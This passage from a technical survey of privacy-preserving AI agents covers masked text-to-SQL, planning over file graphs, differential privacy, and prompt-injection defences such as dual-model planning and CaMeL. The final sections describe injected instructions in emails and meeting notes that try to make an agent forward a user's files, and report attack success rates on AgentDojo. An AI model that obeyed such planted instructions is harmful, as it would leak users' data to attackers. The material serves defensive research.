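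The attack doesn't work on data without repeats. In the contact list, nearly every email address occurs once, so nearly all the frequencies are equal. The attack also needs many rows, or a result that counts the rows for each symbol. A hospital that sends rows can use a new symbol for every occurrence of a value, which hides the frequencies but prevents the planner from linking a patient's admissions. Some encrypted databases offer the same choice for each column. If the owner marks a column for stronger encryption, the server can't compare its values.

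### Masking the hospital question

MaskSQL, the system the hospital database comes from, sends the remote model one masked question and one masked schema, but no rows. It works in three stages.

The first stage runs on the hospital's own machines. A ranking program drops the tables and columns that look irrelevant to the question. A small local model then links the question's words to the remaining tables and columns, matching "New York Hospital" to Hospital.name, "positive" to Patients.hiv_status, and "admit" to the Admissions table. Software then replaces the linked words and the schema's names with symbols. The doctor's question becomes "How many T1 did the V1 T3 with C3 as V2?", followed by notes that V1 belongs to column C7 and V2 to column C3.

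In the second stage, the remote model, GPT-4.1, writes a query in symbols and then checks it for mistakes. For the hospital it could be this:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT T1.C1)
FROM T3
JOIN T1 ON T1.C1 = T3.C10
JOIN T2 ON T2.C6 = T3.C11
WHERE T2.C7 = 'V1' AND T1.C3 = 'V2';
```

The model can write the joins because the masked schema still includes the types and the links between tables. The schema shows that each row of T3 links a row of T1 to a row of T2 and includes a date.

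In the third stage, local software restores the names and runs the query. The small local model then receives the result, along with the original question and schema, and corrects any remaining errors. For example, it can fix a query that searches for "positive" when hiv_status stores 1.

Abedini and colleagues tested MaskSQL on 300 questions from BIRD, chosen because they need nested queries, several joins or other difficult SQL. The table gives execution accuracy.

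| System | Where the query is written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, unmasked | Remotely | 75.7% |
| MaskSQL, masking only people's names, jobs and places | Remotely, from a masked prompt | 62.7% |
| MaskSQL, masking everything | Remotely, from a masked prompt | 55.7% |
| DIN-SQL with Qwen2.5-7B | Locally | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted directly | Locally | 34.3% |

Masking everything lowered the remote model's score by 20 points. Planners on BIRD lost only about two points when they had names and hints but no sample values, so most of what helps a planner seems to be in the names. Still, the symbols work much better than leaving the names out, which brought the Oracle system's score close to zero. MaskSQL does better because it puts the same symbols in the question as in the schema, so the model can match each part of the question to the column it refers to.

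The 55.7% accuracy also depends heavily on the local model. Without its final corrections, accuracy was 35.3%, about the same as when the local model wrote the queries alone. Accuracy fell about as far, to 34.3%, when the local model, rather than ordinary software, restored the names.

MaskSQL beat the best local system by five points, or 15 questions. The local system used four times as many tokens, but its model had only seven billion parameters, and hospitals can now run much better ones. Gemma 4 31B, the open model that Kakkar and colleagues tested, scored about 70% on BIRD's full development set with names and sample values visible. The full set is easier than these 300 questions, so the scores aren't comparable, but a hospital with the hardware for such a model may have little reason to send masked questions to anyone.

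On average, the system masked only 61.4% of the words it should have hidden in a question. The schema was safe because software automatically replaces every name in it. But the local model has to recognise the sensitive words in the question, and any it misses go to the remote company as the doctor typed them.

Abedini and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 the masked questions and schemas and asked it to guess the hidden words. It recovered about a quarter. Out of every 100 sensitive words, about 39 were never masked and GPT-4.1 guessed about 15 more, so fewer than half stayed hidden. Even when people had checked that every sensitive word was masked, GPT-4.1 recovered about 14%.

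The true share is probably higher, because a guess counted only if it matched the original word exactly. An attacker who guessed "infected" instead of "positive" would have been counted as wrong. Masking only names, jobs and places raised accuracy by seven points, but the share of sensitive words that were masked fell by 27 points, to about a third.

### Planning from a map of the files

Much of an agent's work involves files, which have no ready-made schema. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) constructs one. Suppose a developer asks an agent to check the login code for security problems and compare it with the payment code. The project folder contains both programs, a file of live access keys, and a history with the developers' names.

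PlanTwin's local software turns the folder into a graph, with a node for each file and typed links between them. It first classifies each file by type and purpose. It then removes names, paths and keys, and replaces exact sizes and dates with broad categories, such as small, medium or large for size and today, recent or stale for date. Finally, it copies the result into a fixed form that has no field for free text. The remote planner receives one code file labelled as an authentication module, another labelled as a payment module, a container of secrets, and the links between them.

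The planner can't open any of these. It chooses from eight operations, such as comparing two objects or extracting the constraints from a document. PlanTwin aims for operations at the level of "run a security audit on this file", because one that processed the entire project would leave the planner nothing to plan, and one that read a single line would let it extract the file's content bit by bit. A local gatekeeper checks each step, runs it on the real files, and removes sensitive details from the result before the planner receives it.

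The gatekeeper also enforces a *disclosure budget*, a limit on how much the planner may learn about each file over the whole conversation. Every field has a price. A file's kind costs 0.5, its role 2, its sensitivity 1 and its age 0.5. Each label for its contents costs 1, each label for a possible use 0.5, and each link to another file 3. If $\Delta_t(o)$ is the price of what the planner newly learns about file $o$ at step $t$, the running total and the rule for the next step are

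$$B(o) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t(o), \qquad B(o) + \Delta_{T+1}(o) \le \tau(o),$$

where $\tau(o)$ is the file's limit. For example, a document with three content labels and two possible uses costs 8 to describe, and one link brings it to 11. Repeating a known field costs nothing.

Yu and colleagues offer a proof that the budget protects a file's identity. They argue that if revealing a field with $b$ possible values uses at least $\ln b$ of the budget, then a file that was one of $N$ candidates is still one of at least $N e^{-B}$ after the planner has used $B$. But the proof assumes that dividing the candidates into $b$ groups leaves at least $N/b$ in the group that contains the file, which is true on average but false for unusual files. Suppose 99 of 100 files are code and one holds passwords. Revealing that a file is the password container leaves one candidate, but the formula gives a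 minimum of 50. The actual deductions don't meet the proof's condition either. Revealing a file's kind uses 0.5, but even two possible kinds would require $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

### Good plans and good outcomes

Yu and colleagues wrote 60 artificial tasks in ten areas, such as code review, security incidents and database administration, and planted sensitive items in the files. They scored each plan by F1, comparing the operations the planner chose with the ones they expected.

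| Planner | Original files | Obvious identifiers removed | PlanTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.887 | 0.808 |
| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.855 | 0.810 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.788 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.689 |

Working from the graph made little difference for three of the planners. Kimi's score fell by 0.035, about as much as it varied between runs (the same system scored 0.773 in a separate run on 58 of the tasks). Gemini's fell by 0.143, which left it only slightly ahead of handwritten keyword rules that used no language model and scored 0.653. The best local model scored 0.567, but none of the local models tested had more than nine billion parameters.

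The score depends only on which operations the planner chose. A plan that includes a security audit of the login code gets full credit even if the audit misses the flaw. Finding the flaw depends on how good the local software is. The experiment therefore shows that a planner can often choose suitable steps without reading the files, but it doesn't show whether the developer would get a useful review.

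All eight operations were also read-only. The gatekeeper can require a person's approval for risky steps, such as deleting a file or sending a request to an outside service, but it never did because the catalogue contained no such steps. A planner that confuses two similar files wastes some time if it only compares them, but could do real damage if it deletes one.

Plan quality was sensitive to the budget. Cutting every limit to a quarter reduced Kimi's score to 0.513, and changing how much of the budget each field used relative to the others lowered it by 8 to 15 points out of 100. Three of the four planners did worse when a small language model classified the files instead of simple rules based on file extensions and text patterns. The model sometimes gave different files nearly identical labels.

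### Picking the file out of a line-up

PlanTwin sent none of the planted items to the planners. Removing only the obvious identifiers let through 16.5% of the items, and 88% on coding tasks. Nothing leaked even when Yu and colleagues switched off the steps that remove names and blur figures, because the fixed form has nowhere to put a name or a key.

But this measure only checks whether the original text appears. A note that reads "[NAME_1], the mayor of [CITY_1], collapsed during the parade" would pass, although anyone in town could identify [NAME_1].

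So Yu and colleagues also tested what an outside adversary could infer. The adversary received a description of one file and had to work out which of 15 candidate files it described. Over 500 trials, random guessing was right 6.6% of the time. Matching on the kind of file raised this to 33.5%, also matching on the file's role raised it to 78.6%, and matching on every visible field raised it to 94.1%. With 30 candidates, matching on every field identified the right file in 88.3% of trials.

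This attack requires the candidates' descriptions, which an outsider could produce for a public code library but usually not for a hospital's private files. It can reveal that a company uses a particular library, perhaps one with a known security hole, or that a leaked document is the one under review. It doesn't reveal a file's contents to someone who doesn't already have them.

The abstract of the paper's first version, from March 2026, reported that no sensitive items were disclosed. The revised abstract limits this claim to passive observers and adds that files may still be identifiable from their structure.

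Yu and colleagues take the result as an argument for the disclosure budget, but their adversary saw every field with no budget in force, and they don't report testing an attack with the budget on. The budget would probably have to be very tight. A file's kind and role together use 2.5 units of the budget, less than a single link to another file, and were enough to identify the file in nearly four trials out of five. They are also the two fields a planner most needs when deciding what to do with a file.

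## What results give away, and how differential privacy limits it

PlanTwin's budget limits what a planner can learn from descriptions of files, but query results need a limit too. Once the hospital sends the planner its count of 17, the planner's view depends on patient data, and noninterference fails. Security researchers call a deliberate exception like this *declassification*. Most useful systems need some. A login screen, for example, has to reveal whether a password was right.

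The designer of an ordinary program can list in advance every result it will release, such as one table of admissions per month. An agent writes new queries for each request, so nobody can approve its answers beforehand. The hospital can only set rules for which kinds of answers the agent may receive and how much those answers may reveal in total.

### Twenty yes-or-no answers

One way to measure a leak is to count the possible sequences of answers. There are $2^k$ sequences of $k$ yes-or-no answers, so they can distinguish at most $2^k$ values. Twenty answers can single out one value among 1,048,576. If the hospital stored each patient's bill in whole dollars up to that number, a planner could ask whether patient 412's bill was above 524,288 dollars, then find the exact bill with nineteen more questions, each halving the remaining range.

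A count over 1,000 patients has 1,001 possible values, so one count can reveal at most almost as much as ten yes-or-no answers. A count requested in good faith usually reveals far less about any one person. But the planner writes the query, and a badly chosen or malicious query can come close to the limit.

Error messages can reveal more than one bit, because some quote the value that caused the error. If a query makes the database system PostgreSQL convert a text column to whole numbers, and a cell contains "positive", the error message includes that word. A planner could trigger this unintentionally while trying to sort numbers that the hospital stores as text. Running time also leaks information if a query does a slow calculation only when patient 412 is positive.

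The executor can avoid much of this by first running each query on an empty copy of the tables, where any error is safe to return in full. For errors on the real rows, the executor can return a fixed message such as "query failed", and it can send every response after the same delay. A failure still reveals up to one bit, so the hospital should count it as an answer.

### Two harmless counts

Suppose the hospital allows only counts, and refuses any count below ten. A neighbour of patient 412 knows that he was the only person admitted to the New York Hospital on 3 May. She asks how many HIV-positive patients that hospital has admitted, and gets 17. She then asks the same question, excluding everyone admitted on 3 May. An answer of 16 means that patient 412 is positive, and 17 means that he is negative.

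This is a *differencing attack*. Both counts satisfy the rule, and a person who checked each output separately would probably approve both. An agent could also run both queries for a harmless reason, such as the doctor remembering that the records for 3 May were incomplete. Lahjouji and Colaco call the general problem compositional leakage, in which each answer complies with the policy but the answers together reveal something that none reveals alone.

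The executor could compare each new query with earlier ones and refuse any that would complete a dangerous combination. This is hard to do well because a combination may involve dozens of queries from several users, and a refusal can itself reveal what the answer would have been. Another option is to add a small random error to every count.

### Rebuilding a column from noisy counts

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, gave a lower limit on how wrong the counts have to be by showing how an attacker can rebuild a secret column from inaccurate answers. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, state the result in a form that fits the hospital.

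There are $n$ patients, and the attacker knows everything about them except one secret bit each. Patient $j$'s bit $b_j$ is 1 if the patient is positive and 0 otherwise. No two patients have identical known details, so the attacker can describe any group of patients by those details and ask how many of its members are positive. Every answer is within $\alpha n$ of the truth. Under these conditions there are two attacks:

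- **Slow attack.** With answers for all $2^n$ possible groups, the attacker recovers all but at most $4\alpha n$ of the secret bits.
- **Fast attack.** With answers for a number of random groups proportional to $n$, the attacker recovers, with high probability, all but $O(\alpha^2 n^2)$ of the bits.

In the slow attack, the attacker looks for any list of guessed bits that fits every answer to within $\alpha n$. Such a list exists because the true one fits. Any list that fits is wrong about at most $4\alpha n$ patients. If it were wrong about more, it would either miss more than $2\alpha n$ positive patients or wrongly mark more than $2\alpha n$ negative ones. The true and guessed counts of positives in that group of patients would then differ by more than $2\alpha n$. But the attacker asked about every group, and both counts are within $\alpha n$ of the answer, so they can differ by at most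 $2\alpha n$.

With 1,000 patients and answers within 50 of the truth, the attacker gets at least 800 patients right. But if only ten patients are positive, answering "negative" for everybody gets 990 right. The guarantee is useful when the disease is common or the errors are small. If every answer is within 1 of the truth, the attacker is wrong about at most four patients, however rare the disease.

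Nobody can ask $2^{1000}$ questions, but an agent can easily send a few thousand queries, so the fast attack is the practical threat. It uses linear programming, a standard method for solving large systems of linear inequalities, to assign each patient a number between 0 and 1 so that the numbers fit all the answers. It then rounds each number to 0 or 1. If the resulting guess is wrong about $m$ patients, a random group contains a random selection of them, so the guess will give counts that are off by about $\sqrt{m}$ for some groups. The attacker can detect this if the noise is smaller. The attack therefore requires noise well below $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 32 for 1,000 patients.

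According to Cohen and colleagues, an attacker can efficiently rebuild a column even if some answers have large errors, as long as at least 75% of them are accurate enough. They describe successful attacks on Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent reconstruction while adding less noise than the theory calls for. The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census as a result of its own reconstruction in 2018.

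Preventing these attacks isn't enough to protect privacy. Suppose the hospital answers every query using the same random half of its patients and doubles the result. No attacker can then rebuild the whole column, because the answers don't depend on the other half. But they can still expose everyone in the sampled half.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person, whatever attack they use. Take two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, such as the two hospital databases that differ only in patient 412's status. A mechanism $M$, meaning software that returns partly random answers, is *ε-differentially private* if for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

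$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the two probabilities are equal, which is noninterference. For larger values, the definition limits how much an answer can change what an observer believes. Suppose the observer knows every other patient's status and thinks patient 412 is equally likely to be positive or negative. After an answer with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ she can be at most 62% sure either way, and after one with $\varepsilon = 1$ at most 73%.

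The usual way to satisfy the definition is to add random noise. The amount depends on the *sensitivity* of the query, the most that one person can change the true answer:

$$\Delta f = \max_{D, D'} |f(D) - f(D')|.$$

A count of distinct patients has sensitivity 1. A count of admissions has higher sensitivity, because one patient may have forty of them. Without a limit on admissions per patient, the sensitivity is unbounded, so the hospital has to set a limit, for example by counting at most five admissions per patient.

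The *Laplace mechanism* returns $f(D)$ plus noise drawn from the density

$$\frac{1}{2b}\, e^{-|x|/b}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta f}{\varepsilon}.$$

Changing one record moves the centre of this curve by at most $\Delta f$. This changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta f / b} = e^{\varepsilon}$, which is the limit set by the definition. Boston University's *Introduction to Differential Privacy* gives the variance as $2b^2$, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\,b$.

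For one count of patients at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $b$ is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The hospital's 17 might come out as 14 or 20, which is accurate enough for many purposes. The neighbour's attack no longer works reliably, because she is trying to detect a difference of one patient by subtracting one answer from another, and the noise in the result has a standard deviation of 4.

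### Many questions on one budget

If the neighbour could ask the same question 100 times and get fresh noise each time, the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.28, and she could round it to the true count. The executor can prevent this by storing its first noisy answer and repeating it. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) applies this remedy to agents. But storing answers doesn't help when the questions differ slightly, so the hospital also needs a *privacy budget*, a limit on the total ε.

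According to the *basic composition* theorem, the ε values of separate answers add up. If twenty counts split a total of $\varepsilon = 1$ equally, each gets 0.05, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of about 28. A count of 17 is then useless, but a count of 3,000 is accurate to about 1%.

*Advanced composition*, which Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010, gives a better total for long series of questions. It uses a slightly weaker guarantee, $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, which adds a small number $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the definition. For $k$ answers at $\varepsilon_0$ each, the total is

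$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_0 \sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta)} + k\,\varepsilon_0\,(e^{\varepsilon_0} - 1).$$

When $\varepsilon_0$ is small, the total grows roughly with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$, because some noisy answers make patient 412 look positive and others negative, so the evidence partly cancels out. The table shows the standard deviation of the noise in each count when all the counts share a total of $\varepsilon = 1$, with $\delta$ at one in a million for advanced composition.

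| Number of counts | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 34 |
| 100 | 141 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 1,414 | 243 |

The simple rule is better for twenty counts. For 1,000 counts, advanced composition reduces the noise to about a sixth, but an error of 243 is still too large to answer most questions about a hospital with 1,000 patients.

Both theorems cover agents, which choose each question after seeing the previous answers. *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) calls such a questioner an adaptive analyst, in contrast to an oblivious one, whose questions don't depend on the answers. To see why basic composition still holds, write the probability of a whole series of answers as a product:

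$$\Pr[a_1, \ldots, a_k \mid D] = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \Pr[a_i \mid D, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1}].$$

Suppose the planner has received the same answers so far from $D$ and from $D'$. It has seen nothing else that depends on the data, so any given next question is as likely with $D$ as with $D'$. The probability of any given answer to that question differs between the two by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon_i}$, and multiplying these factors adds the ε values. The argument fails if the planner also gets exact error messages or running times, because its next question could then depend on the data in a way the budget doesn't cover.

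*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) applies this accounting to an agent that learns from its owner's history. The designer sets a limit on private calls in advance, and every call counts toward it, including retries and calls that return nothing. At the limit, the agent stops and fills the remaining places with public defaults. The analysis also pads the record of calls to a fixed length, so its length doesn't depend on the data. In one example, the agent writes four prompts with at most eight private attempts each, at $\varepsilon = 0.025$ per attempt. By basic composition, the total privacy loss over the 32 attempts is at most $\varepsilon = 0.8$.

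Hod and colleagues point out that data generated from the schema alone uses none of the privacy budget, however often a program reads it. An agent can therefore use less of the budget by debugging its query on invented patient records and then running it once on the real ones.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy treats the schema as public, so adding noise to the counts does not hide what the table and column names reveal. If a hospital uses software to extract a list of diagnoses from the rows, it needs a differentially private mechanism to release that list.

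The guarantee also doesn't stop anyone from learning facts about whole populations, such as patterns an insurer could use to charge a group more. It doesn't protect the hospital's own secrets either. A competitor can learn roughly how many operations the hospital performs from a noisy count, because the noise is only large enough to hide one patient.

Differential privacy can't usefully answer questions that need one exact record. If a doctor asks what dose patient 412 takes, the definition requires that any answer be almost as likely as it would be if the dose were different, so no differentially private mechanism can give the doctor a reliable answer. Such questions need ordinary permission rules, and the exact answer should go to the doctor's screen and not to the planner.

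### Starting from the accuracy

In *accuracy-first* privacy, the analyst states the accuracy she needs, and the system finds the smallest ε that provides it. A doctor, for example, rarely knows what ε she wants but may know that an error of ten patients wouldn't matter. APEx, which Chang Ge, Xi He and colleagues presented in 2019, is one such system. The analyst gives it a query, an error limit and an acceptable chance of exceeding that limit. APEx then picks the suitable mechanism with the smallest privacy loss, or rejects the query if the loss could exceed the remaining privacy budget. It bases the rejection on the worst-case loss, so that the rejection itself doesn't leak information about the data.

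For a single count the calculation is simple. Laplace noise exceeds $t$ in either direction with probability $e^{-\varepsilon t}$, so keeping the error within $t$ with probability $1-\beta$ requires

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{t}.$$

Keeping a count's error to at most 50 patients, with 95% confidence, requires a privacy budget of about 0.06. Keeping it to at most 10 requires 0.3, and to at most 1 requires 3. A total budget of 1 therefore allows sixteen counts accurate to within 50 patients or three accurate to within 10, but none accurate to within 1.

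This suits agents, which could request a rough count while exploring and a precise one at the end. Lahjouji and Colaco consider it the natural approach when an important decision depends on the answer, but they know of no deployed agent that negotiates accuracy against privacy. Accurate answers still use as much of the privacy budget as they otherwise would, so a planner that requests high accuracy each time will exhaust it after a few questions.

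### Findings that hold up on new patients

Limited access to data can also make an analyst's findings more reliable. Suppose an agent wants to predict which of 100 patients will return within a month, and tests 1,000 columns of random coin tosses. A typical column matches the outcome for about 50 patients, give or take five, but the best of the 1,000 will match for about 66. The agent would be wrong to report that this column is 66% accurate, because it will be right for only about half of new patients.

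The usual protection is a holdout, a set of records that the analyst saves for testing the final model. It is safe to use once. If the agent tests a model on the holdout, adjusts it and tests again, the model gradually fits chance patterns in the holdout as well.

In 2015 Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout*. The analyst works freely with a training set but can access the holdout only through software. For each proposed finding, the software compares the results on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly random threshold, it returns the holdout's result with noise added. This uses up the budget mainly on false findings, so the analyst can confirm many true ones.

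Differential privacy also limits overfitting. To overfit, an analyst has to adapt her questions to the particular people in the sample, and she can't do that if no single person has much effect on the answers. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) states that if the interaction is differentially private and its answers are accurate for the sample, they are also accurate for the population the sample came from. But to estimate $m$ averages chosen one after another to within a small fixed error, an analyst needs a sample whose size grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. An agent that tests ten thousand ideas on a few hundred patients is still likely to find patterns that don't hold in the population.

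### Agents behind a private interface

Several recent systems combine a language model with differential privacy and divide the work much as a content-blind agent does. The model plans, and other software processes the data and adds the noise. Nothing the model does with a noisy answer can weaken the privacy guarantee, so the hospital needn't trust it with that answer. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* relies on this property. Software groups conversations and selects keywords for each group under differential privacy, and a model then summarises the group from the keywords without seeing the conversations.

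*LAFA* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for data that stays on people's own devices, with one record on each. A user might ask for a university's average salary and the difference between professors and PhD students. GPT-4 splits this into simpler questions and turns each into a sequence of operations: filter, encrypt, add up, add noise, decrypt and calculate. An existing privacy system carries these out. The model gets the column names and the correct order of operations from templates.

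On two sets of 20 questions, the planner produced valid plans for 100% and 95%. A single prompt with one worked example produced them for 75% and 60%, and the planner without templates produced none. The system also merges steps that several parts of a question share, which on one set cut the average number of noise-adding steps from 5.65 to 3.70. With a fixed total ε, split evenly, that would reduce the noise in each answer by about a third. But Ji and colleagues report no ε and don't measure how close the noisy answers are to the true ones. The plan also includes the step that adds the noise, so the privacy system has to enforce that step even if the model omits it.

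Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury (2026), in *PIMENTO*, report their privacy budget. Their system turns hospital notes into a database and answers English questions with noisy counts. They noticed that two correct queries for the same question can need very different amounts of noise. To count the patients who got a certain drug from cardiologists, a query can link each prescription directly to the doctor, or link medication orders to visits and visits to doctors. Both give the same count. But one cardiologist may have written hundreds of prescriptions, while a visit usually has only a few orders, so changing one row can affect the direct query far more.

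The schema doesn't show which query needs less noise, because that depends on the rows. Testing the candidates on the real rows would leak information about them. PIMENTO therefore uses $\varepsilon = 1.6$ once to create a synthetic copy of the database, and the model searches for a good query on the copy. Each final answer from the real data uses another $\varepsilon = 1.0$, and $\delta$ is one in a million for both steps. For 886 test questions, the table shows how often the chosen query was correct, and how often it was also the correct query that needs the least noise.

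| Model | Correct, prompted directly | Correct, PIMENTO | Correct with least noise, prompted directly | Correct with least noise, PIMENTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiYanSQL 32B | 77.7% | 81.8% | 49.1% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 79.7% | 83.0% | 28.7% | 74.6% |
| Phi-4 | 71.3% | 79.6% | 42.1% | 71.2% |

Most of the improvement is in reducing noise, since the models already wrote correct queries fairly often. These percentages measure which queries the models chose, though, and a correct query can still return a count too noisy to be useful.

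The privacy budget is also large. One question uses a total epsilon of 2.6. After ten questions the total is 11.6, which allows the probability of some outputs to differ by a factor of about 100,000 between two neighbouring databases. A formal guarantee that weak provides little protection in the worst case, and advanced composition doesn't help when each answer uses 1.0. The definition protects one row of a private table, so a patient with ten visits, who can have ten rows, gets correspondingly less protection.

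Sadia and colleagues also propose adding less noise for users who are already allowed to see some of the records. For example, the noise doesn't need to hide patients' records from a researcher who has permission to read them for her own study. When they made 90% of the main records visible in an experiment, the noise fell by between 11% and 56%, depending on the dataset. They had to grant this access artificially because the policies in their benchmark didn't produce such cases.

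*SAFENLIDB* (2025) instead aligns the model itself to keep secrets when it writes queries. It reports smaller average errors than language models combined with differential privacy, at every privacy budget it tested. This is unsurprising because it doesn't add noise to protect each person, but it also doesn't mathematically limit what a determined questioner could learn. The comparison does show that wrong queries are a source of error as well as noise. It assigns the maximum noise to every wrong query, and a precise answer doesn't help if the agent counts the wrong patients.

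### Leaks across steps and sessions

A privacy budget works best when every release is a statistic from one database. Agents also read documents, store notes and pass messages to other agents, and they may continue a task the next day. In a June 2026 survey, Lahjouji and Colaco compared nine kinds of protection against six kinds of leak. Only *information-flow control* covered both compositional leakage and inference across sessions, the two kinds of leak they found least protected against.

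Under information-flow control, anything computed from data labelled "secret" inherits the label, and the software blocks labelled data from reaching places where it isn't allowed. If the agent writes a secret diagnosis into its notes on Monday, the note is still secret when another user opens a session on Friday. The survey's finding comes from a literature review, not an experiment, and its authors rate information-flow control for agents as still emerging. Most of their ratings assume a curious observer who doesn't actively attack the system.

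Labels don't determine how much a permitted answer reveals. The count of 17 comes from secret data, so it inherits the label, and the planner can't have it until somebody decides to remove that label. Differential privacy gives a reason to remove the label, because it limits what the count reveals about any patient. The two methods are therefore complementary, but Lahjouji and Colaco describe combining them into one guarantee for a whole task as an unsolved problem. *ToolMinimize* (August 2026), which cuts unnecessary personal details from an agent's tool calls, still lists the build-up of information across sessions as an open problem for such software.

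For noisy counts alone, the hospital can track use of the privacy budget across sessions, but it still has to decide whose use to add together. If every user has a separate budget of $\varepsilon = 1$, ten users can share their answers and have a combined budget of 10. A single budget for all users prevents this, but one careless agent can use it up in an afternoon and leave nothing for the researchers.

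## Planners that never read untrusted text

The designs described so far hide secret data to keep it from leaking through the planner. A stranger's email may contain nothing private, but it can change what the agent does if the planner reads it. A designer can therefore also withhold text to protect the planner's decisions.

### Instructions hidden in data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how an ordinary agent joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and every tool result into one string, and sends all of it to the model at each step. Nothing in that format stops the model from following an instruction that arrived in a tool result. Attackers exploit this in prompt injection. For instance, a user may ask for a summary of recent emails, and one of them may contain an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox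 to an outside address.

Developers can train models to ignore instructions in untrusted text, or mark the text so that the model can recognise it, but neither method guarantees protection. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that marking protects the agent only if the model respects the marks. It cites work by Milad Nasr and colleagues, who used attacks that adapt to the defence to break twelve recent defences, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends restricting the agent instead, so that the software around the model makes it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once the model has read it.

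### One model plans and another reads

Simon Willison proposed the best-known design of this kind in 2023. In the dual-model pattern (usually "dual LLM"), a *privileged* model receives the user's request and has the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a *quarantined* model without tools. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain, ordinary software called the orchestrator stores the quarantined model's answer under a symbol and shows the privileged model only the symbol. The privileged model can pass the symbol to a tool, and the orchestrator fills in the value when it makes the call. The symbol works like the placeholders that protect privacy, though the value it hides may be public.

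Suppose Alice tells her assistant, "Send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting." The privileged model doesn't know Bob's address or which document he wanted, but it can still write the steps:

```
notes   = read_meeting_notes("latest")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title   = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
file    = fetch_document(title)
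send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

Here `ask_reader` sends a question and some text to the quarantined model.

| Part | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged model | Alice's request and the descriptions of the tools | Choose the steps |
| Quarantined model | The meeting notes and the two questions | Answer the questions |
| Orchestrator | The steps and all the values | Call the tools |

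Now suppose another participant has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward all of Alice's files. The quarantined model reads this line and may try to comply, but it has no tool for forwarding anything, and the program has no such step. The model can only give a wrong answer to one of the two questions, though that can still do harm. If it gives the other participant's address as Bob's, the program follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the wrong person.

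### Tags on every value

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, adds a defence against wrong values. Its planner writes the whole program in advance, in a restricted version of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the tags, or *capabilities*, that the interpreter attaches to each value. One tag records where the value came from, and another records who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their tags. One policy lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from a trusted source.

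For Alice's request, a sensible policy would allow an attachment only if every recipient may read the file. If only Alice and Bob may read the document, the interpreter would not send it to the other participant. But it would still send Bob the wrong document if the quarantined model named another one that he may read.

The standard benchmark for these defences is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, Slack workspace and travel service. The agent reads data that contains attackers' instructions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted the benchmark in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by dividing each environment's tools among several agents under a coordinating agent. They ran 949 combinations of task and attack on each of five models. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

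| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These runs used no policies, so the improvement came entirely from keeping untrusted text away from the planners. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this test can't show whether CaMeL helps that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune, because a large public competition found attacks that worked on every frontier model it tested.

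The protection makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the two strongest. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on the original AgentDojo tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49 of the 97 tasks, the policies blocked 26, and in the other 22 the plan didn't do what the user wanted.

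### Hiding only what the planner can't trust

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, has a planner that chooses one step at a time and can read trusted results along the way, so it doesn't need the whole plan in advance. Every piece of data has a trust label and a secrecy label. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

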